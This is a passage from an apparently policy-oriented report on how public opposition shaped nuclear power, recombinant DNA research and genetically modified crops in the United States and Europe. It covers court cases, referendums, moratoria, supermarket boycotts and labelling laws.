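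The utilities went to court, arguing that federal law preempted California's. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Congress had reserved radiation safety for the federal government but that states could still decide which power plants they needed and could afford. California had argued that reactors with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, which would make them a bad investment, and the court accepted that as an economic reason. The ruling gave other states a way to block reactors, provided they justified it on economic rather than safety grounds.

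Montana was one of the six states that rejected restrictions on nuclear power in 1976. Two years later, 63% of its voters approved sharp restrictions, although the state had no reactors and no utility was close to building one. This made the measure easy to pass, because nobody had much to lose by it, but also meant that it probably didn't prevent any reactors from being built.

National support for building more nuclear plants dropped only after the Three Mile Island accident, according to polls collected in Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). From the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters, and Chernobyl widened the gap. Near Three Mile Island itself, trust in the authorities took months to collapse. In April 1979, just after the accident, 69% of local residents approved of the government's handling of it. By March 1980, after damaging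 reports about the regulator and a dispute over releasing radioactive gas from the plant, only 32% did.

Majority opinion in the United States turned against nuclear reactors about five years after utilities had stopped buying them in large numbers, so it can't have caused the collapse in orders. If the public contributed, it was through a determined minority who used hearings and lawsuits.

### How opponents can make a reactor more expensive

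Opponents can raise the cost of a reactor even without winning their case. For example, a group might challenge a licence and draw attention to a weakness in the cooling system, leading the regulator to write a stricter rule and apply it to reactors already under construction. Engineers then redraw the plans, and workers may have to tear out pipes and cables they have just installed. Meanwhile, the utility keeps paying its crew, and interest builds up on everything spent so far because the plant earns nothing until it opens.

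Delay and high interest rates make each other worse. Imagine a plant with $1 billion of construction spending, spread evenly over the years it takes to build:

| Construction time | Interest added at 7% a year | Interest added at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | about $190 million | about $350 million |
| 12 years | about $540 million | about $1.1 billion |

In this example, the delay alone adds $350 million and the higher rate alone adds $160 million, but together they add more than $900 million. Over $400 million of that arises only when both occur. If protesters caused the delay and inflation caused the high rates, there is no correct way to divide that amount between them. Real cases are harder because utilities also deliberately delayed plants when they did not need the electricity.

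The most important American lawsuit concerned two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. Anthony Roisman, a lawyer for environmental groups, persuaded a federal appeals court in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to study the environmental effects of reactors much more thoroughly. The ruling covered every reactor under construction or awaiting a licence. It clearly slowed licensing, but utilities still ordered more reactors in each of the next two years than they had in 1971.

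Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that democracies are especially prone to this sort of delay, because citizens can keep objecting after a plant is approved and regulators cannot guarantee that the rules will stay the same. Regional and local governments may matter too. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants around the world were all sensitive to how much authority these governments had. If so, part of the problem is that people dislike having any large power station nearby.

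The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island faced delays, high costs and local opposition, and it never entered commercial service. Writing in the mid-1980s, the journalist Lanouette counted its completion among the industry's few recent successes, though it had taken 12 years and $4.2 billion. After Three Mile Island, the regulator required an evacuation plan for the area around each plant, which gave the county government a veto it had not had when construction began. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could work on a crowded island and refused to take part in one. In 1989 the utility agreed to sell the finished plant to New York State for one dollar so that the state could close it.

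### What else raised the cost

Koomey and Hultman put most of the blame on slower growth in electricity use, excess generating capacity and high interest rates. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. They had 35% more by 1975 and between 30% and 41% more from then until 1984, so many had good reason to build slowly or stop. Interest rates peaked at around 20% around the time of the accident.

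The industry also managed its projects badly. Some companies began construction with as little as 10% of the design finished, which almost guaranteed expensive changes later. They also offered reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when the largest they had run produced about 200, assuming that scaling up would work as it had for coal plants.

Construction records support a mixed explanation. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of American cost data. More than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering work and supervising labour, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings, the heavy structures around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Later plants built to the same design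 also tended to cost more than the first, whereas the cost of most manufactured goods falls as more are made.

AI Impacts goes much further and claims that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Construction records do not support a figure close to that for the direct cost of complying with rules. Regulation may also have indirectly caused some of the soft costs, for example when engineers spend months documenting a weld, so its true share is probably larger than the hardware figures suggest. But not every rule came from public pressure. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama exposed real faults that a competent regulator would have acted on anyway.

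Other countries provide a rough check. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compares 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the others and fell in South Korea, so reactors do not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of them. But Koomey and Hultman point out that France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, even though none of them had an accident like Three Mile Island.

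Recent American reactor projects have struggled even without a large protest movement against them. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors after long delays and cost overruns. By then the estimated cost of two more in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $23 billion, and it kept rising. Makarin and colleagues put the cost of recent Chinese reactors at about $2 billion each and the construction time at four to six years. Chinese builders face far less opposition, but they also have steady orders and experienced crews. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025) credits China's industrial policy with bringing costs down.

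Evidence on demand, borrowing and management suggests that public opposition caused at most a modest share of the increase in the cost of nuclear power before 1979. It may have caused a larger share afterwards for plants that were still unfinished, but no study has cleanly isolated its effect. Some defenders of nuclear power think protest hardly mattered. Devanney argues that reactors were already uneconomic by 1975, and that the first protest against nuclear power as such took place that year, at Wyhl in Germany. His argument about cost is stronger than his date for the protests, which is too late. Objections from citizens had already helped to stop planned reactors in New York City and at two sites in California in the 1960s, and by 1974 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader was demanding the shutdown of every plant in the United States.

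### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel lobby

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, scattering radioactive material across much of Europe. In Finland the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%, while the unfavourable share rose from 32% to 44%. Swedish districts that received more of the fallout gave more votes to the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988.

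Makarin and colleagues tested whether the 1986 Chernobyl accident slowed reactor building. They compared growth in the number of working reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had one. The 15 democracies among them had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. After the accident, the average democracy added about 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, or 1.0 to 1.2 fewer once the researchers allowed for national income or for each country's own trend. In the other 19 countries, growth either did not change or fell by about 0.3 reactors a year, depending on the method.

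The number of working reactors is a flawed measure of Chernobyl's effect, because a reactor starts up many years after the decision to build it. The American reactors that opened in the mid-1980s were ordered before 1979, so growth in the United States was about to stop regardless of Chernobyl. Oil prices also fell sharply in 1986, which made fossil fuels more attractive. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary of the project, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. That explanation is more believable than a sudden fall in new projects, at least for the United States.

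Another explanation for nuclear power's slowdown, which doesn't depend on voters' fears or lobbying, is that it ran out of new markets. IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, summarises a study of when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. From the 1960s to the 1980s, every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity demand adopted nuclear power, except those with very large fossil fuel reserves. By the 1990s, no such markets were left. The study covers only the start of nuclear programmes, so it cannot explain why existing ones stopped growing, but slower growth in electricity demand probably affected both.

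Makarin and colleagues think fossil-fuel companies used the public's fear to turn politicians against a competitor. They examined 37,203 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members were no more likely to vote against nuclear power when they received more money from fossil-fuel companies. Afterwards they were, and the change was concentrated in close votes. In the election cycle of the accident, donations from these companies rose by about 40% relative to those from other firms, although that estimate is imprecise. They jumped again after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

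Similarly, newspapers that already carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more articles against nuclear power after Chernobyl, although fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertisements. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not. British speeches are weaker evidence than American votes, since parliament seldom voted on reactors.

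This evidence does not show how much of the slowdown was due to voters and how much to lobbyists. In a later summary of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Wang, Makarin and Qian simply call both important. Their effects are also hard to separate in principle, because the donations seem to have worked only once the public was afraid. The economist Alex Tabarrok was unimpressed by the lobbying results, writing in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) that this "is just how democracy works".

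Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in building nuclear plants led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel and breathed dirtier air. They multiplied their estimate of lost growth in plants per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 missing plants, and then assumed that each would have saved about 816,000 years of life. They warn against taking the total literally, and any doubt about the number of missing plants also applies to it. But reactors reduce air pollution when they replace coal, so a limit on nuclear power could cause deaths even if the true figure is a small fraction of their estimate.

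### Five European decisions

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt gave the best-known explanation of why similar anti-nuclear movements got different results. He compared how open the political systems of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were to new demands, for example through parties and legislatures, and how well each government could carry out its policies. Opponents mostly lobbied, sued and campaigned in elections in open systems, and were more likely to occupy sites and fight the police in closed ones. The American and West German governments could not easily carry out their plans, so opponents there could cause long delays even without changing national policy.

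Kitschelt classed **France** as a closed political system with a strong government. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge reactor programme without a vote in parliament. A state monopoly, Électricité de France, built the plants, and courts gave objectors little help. Tens of thousands of people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one of them died in a clash with the police, but construction went on. By 1990 nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of French electricity. Opponents did stop a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany, after François Mitterrand promised to drop it and won the presidency in 1981.

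Politics may not fully explain the French nuclear programme. France had little oil or gas, and its state utility could borrow more cheaply than many private American ones. With American interest rates and coal reserves, the French government might have built fewer reactors.

Austria finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and then asked voters whether to switch it on. In November 1978, 50.5% said no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against the reactor to get rid of him. He stayed and won the next election. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks of the referendum, and the plant has never run. This is one of the clearest examples of public opinion placing a binding limit on a technology, though the vote might have gone the other way if Kreisky had spoken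 more carefully.

**Sweden** held its referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot proposed an eventual end to nuclear power. The option to close the country's reactors within ten years got 38.7%. The winner, with 39.1%, allowed Sweden to finish the reactors it was building and retire them later. Parliament then set 2010 as the final date. Sweden went from six working reactors to twelve by 1985 and did not close one under the policy until 1999. For nearly two decades this was absorption, since the fleet doubled despite an official promise to leave nuclear power.

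**Italy** held a referendum on nuclear rules in November 1987, about 18 months after Chernobyl. The questions were narrow, such as whether the government could overrule local councils that refused a site, but politicians treated the large majorities against the existing rules as a rejection of nuclear power. Italy had shut all its reactors by 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new ones, but the Fukushima accident happened three months before a second referendum in June 2011. The government shelved its plans to try to avoid the vote, but it still took place, and about 94% voted against the programme.

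**Germany** took longer to give up nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to retire its reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, by 12 years on average, then reversed the decision within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It shut the oldest reactors almost at once, and that month the Greens won enough votes to lead the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for 58 years. Parliament voted in June to close the rest by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

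Germany's nuclear exit seems to owe more to the antinuclear movement than to the Fukushima accident. Without decades of protest, there would have been no Green Party to threaten Merkel and no 2002 law to return to. France kept its reactors after Fukushima. But the accident did bring Germany's closures forward, which was expensive. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that shutting about half the reactors cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Much of that cost came from burning more fossil fuel near people's homes. In 2021 the government also agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

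Kitschelt's categories fit the 1970s and 1980s better than later events. In 1986 he did not consider Germany's political system especially open, but proportional representation had already let the Greens into parliament, and they were in government by 1998. Accidents mattered most where a decision was already close, because frightened voters could respond through a referendum or a state election, or oppose a half-finished plant. Voters in France had very few such opportunities.

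### Which bans lasted

Ukraine was the first to reverse its restrictions on nuclear power. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Kyiv in 1989, partly against nuclear power, and in 1990 the republic's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing*. Parliament lifted the moratorium two years early, in 1993, when the newly independent country was short of money and fuel. Nuclear power later supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity, according to the Wilson Center, which remarks that countries close to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than some farther away.

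Sweden's parliament voted in 2010 to let companies replace old reactors, and in 2023 it removed the limits on the number and location of reactors. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in 2025. That year Italy's government adopted a bill to allow new reactors, and the Swiss government asked parliament to lift a ban that voters had approved in 2017. In 2021 Montana's legislature repealed the state's 1978 restrictions, and in January 2026 Illinois removed the last of its moratorium. Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors after Fukushima and had restarted 14 by the end of 2025.

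Climate change and energy supply explain most of these reversals. Nuclear power emits very little carbon, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made European governments worry about their gas supply. Public opinion also shifted. In the United States, Gallup found that support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then rose to 61% in 2025. The voters who had feared reactors most were getting older, and younger voters had grown up worrying about climate change instead.

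But repealing a ban has seldom led quickly to a new reactor. Swedish companies built none in the decade after 2010 and closed four old ones because they were losing money. Montana still has no nuclear power plant. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island reopened in 1985 despite strong local objections and ran until 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons American plants closed in those years. Where a technology is already losing money, a ban may make little difference until the price of the alternatives rises.

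Germany and Austria have not reversed their exits from nuclear power, for different reasons. Austria would gain little from repealing its ban because it has plentiful hydropower, and repeal would be difficult because the ban has been in the constitution since 1999. In Germany, the owners have been dismantling the closed plants, so reopening them would be expensive even if the law changed. Closing working reactors is harder to reverse than banning new ones, because the equipment is gradually destroyed and the staff who knew how to run it disperse.

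American policy has gone furthest in the other direction. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up nuclear licensing and construction. Weeks later he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, without giving a cause. Lovering warns in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political control of the regulator could turn the public against nuclear power again. The AEC had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when few critics trusted an agency that both promoted and regulated reactors.

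Demand for electricity is rising again, however, and technology companies now want to buy nuclear power. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island signed a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft's data centres and announced that it would restart the plant.

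## Genetic engineering in laboratories and on farms since 1974

Biologists learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s, and some called for a halt before the technique had hurt anyone. Some experiments stopped for a few months, then went ahead under safety rules. When the same science reached farms two decades later, European supermarkets stopped selling genetically modified (GM) food and governments there stopped approving GM crops, while American farmers planted them on most of the country's maize and soybean fields. Often the same company sold the same seed on both continents, which makes this an unusually good case for studying why public hostility limits a technology in one place and not another.

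### The scientists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. The worry spread in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that DNA from different sources was easy to cut and join into what biologists call recombinant DNA.

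In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself. Most researchers seem to have complied, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. But the pause was voluntary, and it did not stop commercial planning. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique that November, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

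About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later in 1975. It describes three days of technical argument that risked ending without agreement. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what would happen if an engineered microbe made somebody ill. They discussed negligence suits, and one suggested that the secretary of labour might end up with the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks".

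The next morning they agreed that most work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who by then regretted signing the 1974 letter. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. The public had no vote at Asilomar, but fear of what the public and the courts might do helped produce the agreement.

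Asilomar is only partly a model of self-regulation, though people still cite it as one, for instance when AI companies make voluntary commitments. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and a university that ignored them risked losing its grants. Private companies did not depend on those grants, so the guidelines did not bind them.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

In early 1976 Harvard University announced in a short newspaper notice that it planned to renovate a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plans, and in June a local paper ran a cover story on the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, then called public hearings. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat the research as a matter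 of public health, like a leaking sewer, because cities already had broad powers over public health.

The council halted the research for three months that summer, though sources disagree about how much of it. Scheffler describes a moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city. According to Time's *Doomsday* (1977), Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed at the council's request to halt only work that needed P3 laboratories, the second most secure of the NIH's four levels (P1 to P4).

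The council also appointed a review board of ordinary residents, including clerical workers and doctors, who met twice a week through the autumn and questioned scientists from both universities. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work continue under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. The rules, which the city adopted in February, banned P4 research, required inspections and set up a local biohazards committee.

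This limit was binding but modest. The virologist David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT that the city now forbade experiments the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its new laboratory, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or as far away as Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns held similar debates.

Biotechnology companies said publicly that they hated local rules, and some in California chose their sites to avoid them, but companies around Boston came to want such rules. In 1980 Biogen, which Harvard and MIT scientists had helped to found, was looking for an American laboratory. According to an internal document, one reason to prefer Cambridge despite its rules was that the dispute there was over, whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried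 Somerville, a neighbouring town with no rules. About 200 residents came to question the company, the aldermen refused it a permit, and it eventually moved to Cambridge.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it resisted a yearly review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a plant and did not want the city to be able to close it at each review. The council agreed to a yearly inspection instead. By 1982 residents had stopped attending Biogen's hearings, and Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes. About 90 communities around Boston had their own rules by 2024, many written to attract the industry.

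Scheffler's evidence comes from one region, and these companies had more reason to compromise than most because they badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Still, it suggests that a developer may prefer a town with strict rules it can plan around to a friendlier town whose policy might change.

### Why Congress passed no law

In early 1977, most people in Washington expected a federal law on genetic engineering. A committee of government agencies had concluded that new legislation was necessary, and members of both houses had bills ready. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

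Safety standards caused surprisingly little argument, because nearly everyone assumed that the law would apply the NIH guidelines to everybody. The main dispute was over preemption, or whether federal law would override local rules like those of Cambridge. Harvard wanted a federal law that did, and it withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the preemption provision, The Harvard Crimson reported. A later House version restored strong preemption, but Kennedy's bill did not include it.

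At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into something that could cause an epidemic. Scientists lobbied hard with this evidence, and in September Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill. Members of Congress introduced more bills over the next few years, but none became law.

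The order of events makes it hard to believe that Asilomar kept Congress from legislating. Time reported that the meeting had drawn newspapers' attention to the subject and led them to print frightening headlines, and Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. Pressure for a statute peaked when the NIH guidelines were already in force, so self-regulation had not satisfied Congress. New evidence, lobbying and the quarrel over preemption changed the outcome.

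Self-regulation probably made it easier for Congress to drop the subject. Once the hazard seemed small, members could let the bills die knowing that university research would still be supervised. This fits the finding of Malhotra and colleagues that quite modest voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law. But Congress had lost interest by the time private companies became the main users of recombinant DNA in the 1980s, and only cities such as Cambridge had rules that bound those companies.

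The stronger defence is that Congress was right not to act. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and Fredrickson observed in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared, though he thought it unfair to judge the meeting by what people learned later. If the research was fairly safe, a licensing commission would have slowed useful medicine for little benefit. By 1982, bacteria with an added human gene were making insulin for diabetics. But the case is weak evidence of how well self-regulation works when the danger is real, because no serious accident ever tested it.

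In December 2015 President Obama signed a spending bill in which Congress barred the drug regulator from considering applications for trials that aimed to treat disease by altering the genes of human embryos. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) criticises the ban for cutting a public discussion short. Few companies were ready to run such trials, so Congress risked little by passing it.

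### How European shops closed the market

In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate beef. Ministers had spent years insisting that beef was safe. That November the first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary ones. Farmers had planted the GM soybeans to make weeding easier, and shoppers got no benefit they could see or taste.

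Shoppers had been willing to buy some GM food. In early 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, which was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well at first. Shoppers had no such choice with the soybeans, because soya goes into a huge range of processed foods and nobody had kept GM and ordinary beans apart.

Opposition rose over the next three years in every country the Eurobarometer surveys covered, though by very different amounts. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach Us* (Mohorčich 2018), a study for people promoting cell-grown meat, collects the figures.

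| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed to GM food, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |

In Britain the share rose from a third to just over half. George Gaskell, a social psychologist whose work Mohorčich cites, found that press coverage increased before attitudes worsened, but that European papers were not reliably more negative than American ones. He suspected that the amount of coverage mattered more than its tone. People may reasonably decide that something is wrong with a subject if it is in the news every week.

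The British supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand goods. Other chains followed, and within about two years nearly every large supermarket and food manufacturer in western Europe had made a similar promise.

A few supermarket chains could do this because they sat between farmers and shoppers. Each company in the food supply has to satisfy the company it sells to. When a supermarket asks for biscuits without GM soya, the biscuit maker asks its ingredient supplier, which asks the importer, which has to find a farmer who didn't grow GM soya. Because a handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, activists needed to persuade perhaps half a dozen executives rather than 60 million people. The chains also sold many of those groceries under their own names, so they would take the blame if anything went wrong.

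The executives had little reason to resist. GM soya saved farmers some money, but it barely changed the price of a biscuit in a supermarket. Once competitors had dropped it, any supermarket that kept it would become the shop that still sold GM food. The same pressure would have worked much less well against a product that customers valued, and Europeans never objected much to GM insulin.

Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soybeans, tried to win over the British public in the summer of 1998 by spending about £1 million on newspaper advertisements. These were unusually conciliatory, and some gave the contact details of critics such as Greenpeace so that readers could hear the other side. Britain's advertising watchdog later upheld several complaints about the campaign's claims. In the autumn of 1998 Stanley Greenberg, a pollster working for Monsanto, described an "ongoing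 collapse of public support" in a memo that Greenpeace obtained and published. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

The advertisements may not have caused the fall in support. Prince Charles attacked GM food in a national newspaper that June, and in August a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed his laboratory rats, which other scientists disputed. But the company, which nobody had elected, was asking the public to trust it about food two years after the BSE announcement, and its campaign kept the subject in the news. Advertising didn't absorb public opposition in this case, though it later did in California.

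### The halt on approvals

European governments stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, said they would block further approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this moratorium, but GM crops needed permission and ministers withheld it. The stricter rules came into force in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food.

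The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that bans in six member states were not based on a proper risk assessment, but it did not decide whether GM food was safe. The EU had little to change because it was already approving imports again, and the ruling could not require supermarkets to stock GM food.

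Very few farmers in Europe have ever grown GM crops. Since the moratorium, the EU has approved only one new crop for planting, a potato for industrial starch, in 2010. Its maker withdrew it from Europe in 2012, and an EU court annulled the approval the next year. That left one insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain, where opposition had been lowest in the 1996 survey. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on local farming, and 17 countries and four regions soon opted out. Governments that wanted a ban no longer had to claim, against the advice of the EU's own scientists, that the crops were dangerous.

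The limit has held for more than a quarter of a century, longer than most of the nuclear bans, but it does not extend to animal feed. Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year to feed its pigs, chickens and cattle. Most of it is GM, and the law does not require a label on the meat. Most shoppers don't know this. Europe's farmers would have trouble replacing the feed and have never pressed for a ban on it.

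European hostility to GM crops also affected people elsewhere who had no say in it. As with nuclear power, limits could harm others even when the people who demanded them felt no burden themselves. Mohorčich reports that poor countries feared losing European customers if they grew GM crops, and that others took Europe's caution as a sign that something must be wrong with the crops. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia's government refused American maize because some of it was GM, partly out of concern for its exports.

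### American fields and American buyers

Americans were initially less worried than Europeans. In 1995 as many as 73% supported GM crops, and opposition in the polls that Mohorčich gathered rose by no more than eight percentage points over the next five years. But unease did grow, and in a 2013 New York Times poll about three-quarters of respondents said they were concerned about GM ingredients in their food, and 93% wanted them labeled.

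By then GM crops were too widespread to stop. The area planted with them worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to nearly 40 million in 1999, much of it in the United States. American farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90% of their soybean, maize and cotton land. Federal regulators treated the crops much like ordinary ones and required no label, so most people ate GM ingredients for years before they thought about it.

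The GM crops that failed in the United States were mostly ones people eat directly. In the mid-1990s Monsanto began selling the NewLeaf potato, which resisted the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers could spray much less. Regulators had approved it, but restaurant chains, including McDonald's, then told their suppliers they did not want it because they expected campaigns against GM french fries. Monsanto gave up on the potato in 2001. When another company introduced a GM potato that bruised less in 2014, McDonald's said it had no plans to buy that one either.

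Much the same happened to GM wheat. American farmers export about half their wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe warned that they would buy elsewhere if GM grain got into the supply. Many farmers who grew GM soybeans turned against GM wheat, and Monsanto shelved it in May 2004. Two months later the Food and Drug Administration finished its review without finding a safety problem. Even in China, farmers who began growing GM virus-resistant tobacco in 1992 stopped a few years later because American cigarette makers worried about their customers.

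In each of these cases, buyers imposed a binding limit without a statute, and most of the public knew nothing about it. The potato chains acted because they expected protests, not because protests had hurt their sales. Their executives may have overestimated the public's hostility, which makes the role of public opinion hard to measure. Shoppers had quite willingly bought the first GM food on the market, the Flavr Savr tomato, in 1994, and its maker had labelled it and printed a telephone number for questions on the packet. The tomato failed because the company, which had expertise in genetics but not in handling fruit, couldn't get it to shops cheaply, and at one point workers had to unload crushed tomatoes with shovels.

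### Proposition 37

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many GM foods without banning any. The food industry still took it seriously, because European manufacturers had changed their recipes to avoid such labels, and no company could easily ignore a state with 38 million people.

| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Poll, September 2012 | 61% | 25% |
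| Poll, late October 2012 | 44% | 42% |
| Vote, 6 November 2012 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran both polls. Between the two polls, opponents began a heavy television advertising campaign. They spent about $46 million in all, while supporters spent roughly $9 million. Monsanto gave the opponents around $8 million, and DuPont, PepsiCo and other large companies gave millions more.

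The advertisements attacked the measure itself and seldom defended GM food. They claimed that it would raise a family's grocery bill by as much as $400 a year, a figure from a study the campaign had paid for. They also mocked its exemptions, under which some pet food containing meat would have needed a label but a steak would not, and warned of lawsuits against small grocers. A voter who wanted labels could still come away thinking the law was badly written.

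This is a fairly pure case of absorption. Most people favoured the general idea but cared about it only moderately, and a well-funded opponent had six weeks to argue that it had drawbacks. The advertising explains only part of the drop, since ballot measures commonly lose support as voters learn the details, and newspapers across the state also recommended a no vote. But opponents outspent supporters five to one and the final margin was under three points, so the money probably decided the result.

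The industry then used the same method in Washington State in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014. Labelling measures lost narrowly in both states, by only 837 votes out of about 1.5 million in Oregon. In Washington, a grocery trade association received an $18 million penalty for concealing the names of the food companies that gave it money.

### Vermont's law and the federal one

Opponents of labelling could not use television advertisements as effectively against a bill in a small legislature. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on GM food from July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had already passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough neighbouring states did the same. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued Vermont but failed to get the law suspended.

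Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, about 0.2% of the American population, but it almost set national labeling policy. Food companies pack for the whole country, and separate boxes for one state would have been inconvenient, so in early 2016 Campbell, General Mills and several others said they would label their products nationwide.

The companies also asked Congress for help. In July 2016 both houses passed a national disclosure law by large majorities, and President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's had taken effect. It preempted every state labelling law, much as state legislatures were then cancelling towns' bans on fracking. Supporters of labelling got a national rule, but it was weaker than Vermont's. Companies could disclose the information through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, and the law used the unfamiliar word "bioengineered". The Department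 of Agriculture made compliance compulsory only from 2022 and exempted highly refined ingredients, such as many sugars and oils, in which no altered genes could be detected. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled this exemption unlawful.

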